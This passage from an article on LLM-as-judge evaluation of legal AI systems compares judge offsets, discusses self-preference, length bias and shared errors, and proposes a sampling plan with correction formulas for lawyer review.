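| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 62% | 62% |
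| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 71% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 59% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 88% | 58% |

All the judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order, and their rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. But the pass rate would have been 88% with one judge and 58% with another. Relative to the reviewers' grades, five of the six judges also graded models more leniently than people, so a team that uses student exams to measure the gap between a judge's grades and the reviewers' may correct models' scores by the wrong amount.

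Nobody can safely guess the direction of an offset either. In Colombia, GPT-5.4 graded more strictly than the expert. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave them much higher scores than the examining committee did, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had found.

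### Family, length and shared mistakes

A language model used as a grader may favour answers from its own model family, perhaps because they resemble its own writing. Manrique and colleagues could test this because GPT-5.4 both graded answers and wrote some of them. It scored its own answers 0.70 points lower than the human team did, and the other models' answers 0.48 points lower on average, so it graded its own answers slightly more strictly. But with about 21 checked answers per model, that difference could easily be chance.

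The German team replies that a large bias is unlikely because judges from different companies ranked the systems alike. Their figures do contain one possible case of a small bias. GPT-5.4-mini gave its own solutions an average of 58.6, above its average of about 55 for all twelve systems, while the other five judges all scored those solutions below their own averages. It did not similarly favour the larger GPT-5.4, which four of the other judges ranked higher than it did. A sensible precaution is to use a judge from a company whose systems are not in the comparison, or two judges from different companies.

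Possible bias towards long answers is a harder problem. In the Colombian data, longer answers tended to score higher for correctness, with a correlation of 0.21 across individual answers. Manrique and colleagues reply that stronger models write more and that the score rightly credits the additional correct content. This is plausible, but length itself may also have raised the scores. The German judge at least did not reward length automatically. It marked 992 of 6,959 solutions to the published cases as long but shallow, most often those by the leading models. The lawyers' sample allows a direct test, because if the judge favours length, its scores will exceed the lawyers' by more on long answers than on short ones.

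The biggest worry is that the judge may make the same legal errors as the model it grades. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. There were only three wrong options, so some of this agreement is coincidence, but most of it isn't. A majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A panel of judges may therefore agree on a mistake.

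With a reference answer, the judge doesn't need to know the law to grade the points that the reference covers, but it may have to rely on memory for a citation that the reference doesn't mention. GPT-5.4 rated 90.3% of its own citations correct, the best result of any model. It may deserve the score, but a model that misremembers an article when it writes may make the same mistake when it grades. The human team's citation results cover all the models together, so they can't show whether GPT-5.4's score is accurate. Looking up a sample of the citations that the judge accepted would show this.

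### Dividing 120 hours of lawyers' time

Suppose a firm wants to choose among four systems. It has 300 questions with reviewed reference answers, which makes 1,200 answers, and can spare 120 hours of lawyers' time. At half an hour per answer, lawyers would need 600 hours to read everything once. This is one way to divide the work:

| Lawyers' task | Amount | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the judge's criteria | 300 questions | 3 minutes | 15 |
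| Blind-score a stratified sample | 30 questions, 120 answers | 30 minutes | 60 |
| Score part of the sample a second time | 10 questions, 40 answers | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Read suspicious answers | 30 answers | 30 minutes | 15 |
| Compare the two best systems side by side | 100 pairs | 6 minutes | 10 |

The judge grades all 1,200 answers for accuracy, specificity and practical usefulness as separate scores. The blind sample then corrects its level for each system:

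corrected average = judge's average over all 300 answers + average of (lawyer's score − judge's score) over the 30 checked answers

If the judge's average score for a system is 3.1 and the lawyers score its checked answers 0.4 higher on average, the corrected average is 3.5. Each system needs its own correction because the offsets can differ. In Colombia they ranged from −1.04 to +0.36 across models, though some of that spread is noise.

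If scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the judge's scores correlate with the lawyers' at 0.7, the corrected average has a margin of error of about ±0.31. The lawyers' 30 scores alone would give ±0.39, so the judge improves the estimate only modestly. With this simple formula, a judge whose correlation is below about 0.5 makes the estimate less precise. The greater benefit is that the judge scores every question, so it can show that a system does badly in an area of law that has only two or three questions in the lawyers' sample.

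If two systems' corrected averages differ by less than about 0.4, the gap is too small to rank them, and the firm uses the side-by-side comparisons. Different lawyers compare the two best systems' answers to 100 questions without knowing which system wrote which answer. If one system wins on 60 or more questions, the firm can be fairly confident that lawyers prefer it.

The second scores show how far the lawyers agree with one another, which limits how closely the judge can be expected to match them.

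An answer is suspicious if two judges differ on it by two points or more, if it lacks a required deadline or section number, or if it has a citation that a program can't find in a database. Enguehard and colleagues tested a similar division of work. They cleared answers that LeMAJ had given full marks for correctness and at least 0.80 or 0.85 for relevance, and sent the rest to lawyers. This saved up to 50% of the review time on the private contracts and 30% on the public ones, but the saving doesn't show how many wrong answers were cleared. The blind sample in the plan above gives an estimate of that number, because it includes answers that raised no suspicion. The lawyers' scores for the suspicious answers stay out of the averages, because those answers weren't chosen at random.

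If the firm starts with a dozen systems instead of four, it can use multiple-choice questions to shortlist them without any lawyers. In the Colombian study, the models' ranking on those questions correlated at 0.94 with their ranking for free-text correctness. But the percentages don't show how correct a model's free-text answers will be. GPT-5.4 got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right but averaged only 0.451 for correctness in free text.

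The firm does not use overlap metrics to choose the system. It keeps them for regression testing after the supplier changes a prompt or the search tool, because they always give the same text the same score, while an LLM judge's marks can vary. When GPT-5.4-mini marked the same German solutions three times, its marks for a single solution typically varied by 3.45 points out of 100. If the overlap score drops, the judge grades the new answers, and lawyers read those whose grades fell the most. If the supplier replaces the model itself, the lawyers need to score a new blind sample, because the judge's old offset may not apply to the new model's answers.
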